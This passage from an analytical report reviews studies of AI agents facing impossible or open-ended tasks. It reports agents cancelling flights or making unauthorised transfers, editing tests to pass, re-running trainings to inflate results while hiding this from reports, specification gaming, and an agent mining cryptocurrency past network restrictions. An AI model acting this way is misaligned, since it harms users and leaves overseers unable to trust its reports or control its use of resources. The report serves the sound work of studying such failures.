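Many of the changes made a task ambiguous or risky but not impossible, so the 59.5% score doesn't measure how well agents handle impossible tasks. Agents handled missing tools best, with an average score of 67% (96.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro), and conflicting evidence worst, at 28%. GPT-5.5 got about 75% of the missing-tool pairs right, which fits reasonably well with Cheng and colleagues' finding that it stopped in about 76% of their impossible tasks.

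Liu and colleagues also recorded how the agents failed. The following figures cover the tasks in which they should have held back:

| What the agent did | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Held back and said so | 59.9% |
| Took no harmful action but didn't report the problem | 17.8% |
| Went ahead | 19.7% |
| Went ahead and then claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

The rarest failure is probably the worst, since it leaves the user with both the damage and a false assurance. In one task, seven models cancelled a customer's flight and only then pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

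In 74% of the failures where a problem came to light during the work, the agent ignored a reason to stop that a tool had already shown it. In the simulation, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 noted that a required check was unavailable, then made an unauthorised $500 transfer anyway.

None of these scores describes the best current agents, because the tests don't cover newer models available by October 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. These newer models may not be better at stopping, since progress in Liu and colleagues' results was uneven. Successive Claude and Gemini models improved at holding back by 13 and 22 percentage points, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at acting and worse at holding back.

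### Faking success

An agent that can't do what its user wants may still be able to pass the test for it. ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark, checks for this by giving coding agents automatic tests that contradict the written instructions. An agent can pass only by breaking the instructions, for example by editing the tests, so every pass is cheating. Leading models at the time often passed. Some cheated much less when they had an explicit way to stop and report the contradiction, which is another reason to let an agent succeed by showing that its task is impossible.

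More recent models also cheat on tasks that can be solved honestly. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI agents, had trouble scoring GPT-5.6 Sol because it cheated. METR usually measures the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that a model can complete half the time. If cheating counts as failure, GPT-5.6 Sol's result is about 11.3 hours. If it counts as success, the result is more than 270 hours, which is beyond what the tests can measure reliably. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours.

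METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so these figures don't measure a fixed trait. But OpenAI also acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheats, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026), which cites the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model.

This matters more in searches where an agent could easily fake success. A false report of a run of sevens is easy to expose, but a claim to have found a better way to train AI models is much harder to check.

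### A costly search for a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new technique for the later stages of training a language model, one that would beat a strong existing method. Human researchers had recently found such a technique, called SDPO, but neither model had seen it. The goal could therefore be met, although the agents had no way to know that. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on an AI chip, worth thousands of dollars, and no access to the internet.

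Neither agent found a method comparable to SDPO. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but only 15% after accounting for how much it slowed training. That improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

Both agents nevertheless reported inflated results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs, whose scores differ by chance, and benefited from the best ones. The best of ten such runs will, on average, score about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical run, even if the new method does nothing. This is the same error as testing data until a result is significant. The repeats were deliberate. Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned the repeats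 only in passing in its final report, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its report.

Owen and Bye are unsure how far this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Whatever the cause, when the remaining resources could no longer advance the search, the agents used them to make it look more successful. The wording of the goal gave them a reason to do this, because only an improvement would count as success. If Epoch had asked for an accurate report on what 3,000 hours of experiments could achieve, reporting that nothing beat the existing method would have been a good result.

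Newer models did better, though they had probably seen SDPO during training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but didn't acknowledge this in its report. Agents can also stop too early, as well as too late. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild SDPO too, but gave up after several failed experiments, even though the method was known to work.

In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, three AI models tried to reduce the time needed to train a small image classifier. Each made five attempts of up to 100 million tokens. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve on the best known solution, which takes 1.98 seconds, so the researchers let them start from an older one that takes 2.59 seconds. As the title indicates, Claude Fable 5 achieved the fastest training but also did the most specification gaming, which means satisfying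 the wording of a goal but not its purpose.

The AI company Prime Intellect had AI agents run a similar search, for ways to train a small language model in fewer steps. The starting method took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. None of the agents found a fundamentally new method, but Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the others by making good use of ingredients similar to known ones. In searches like these, an agent gets partial credit and frequent evidence of progress. An agent looking for a run of sevens gets neither, so we can't infer from success here how an agent would handle a long search without any sign of progress.

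### Trying to get more resources

These experiments show little about whether an agent would try to acquire resources, because the agents had limits set by other people and few ways to exceed them. The planning agents had at most 40 calls for an unsolvable problem. Epoch's agents could have used more computing time, but they worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access.

Systems in which AI agents improve other AI agents work in much the same way. *HarnessBank* (Luo, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes one that repeatedly rewrites the software around a language model and keeps the versions that perform better. It stops after a set number of rounds, or sooner if several rounds in a row bring no improvement. The maximum is needed because every improvement, however small, restarts the count of unsuccessful rounds. The agent that proposes the changes doesn't choose either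 limit.

*HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models can improve such software, runs them in a sandbox that tracks what they spend. According to its ethics statement, nothing in the test rewards agents for acquiring new tools or resources. That is a sensible precaution, but it also means a good record in the test is not evidence of restraint.

BioBlue, a set of tests from 2025, looked more directly at whether language models stop when they have enough. The models managed simple simulations over many steps, some of which required keeping a quantity close to a target, as a body keeps its temperature steady. The models often did this well for a while, then began to push one quantity as high as possible, although their instructions gave them no reason to. This is worrying for any goal that depends on an agent stopping at "enough". However, the models could get more just by naming a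 number, which an agent that needs someone else's hardware cannot do.

At least one documented case involves real hardware. Researchers at Alibaba reported that ROME, an agent they were training, had used some of their processors to mine cryptocurrency and had got around network restrictions, although none of its tasks called for either. They discovered this after a firewall raised an alarm. The case shows that an agent can put computing power to unauthorised use without anyone prompting it. It is weaker evidence for the argument about search goals, because nobody has shown that the mining helped the agent with a task. The agent may have started mining because it tried all sorts of commands during training.

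Current agents often persist with hopeless tasks and sometimes misreport the results, but we don't know how often they would take more resources to continue a search. A direct test would give an agent a long search with an unknown outcome, a budget too small to finish it and a way to get more. It would then vary the chance of success to see whether the agent's demands changed. An agent that asked for as much computing power to find a thousand sevens as to find 16 would behave like the maximiser in the thought experiment. The market-research agent that stopped at $1.83 when it could have spent $5 is encouraging, but it was able to finish its work.
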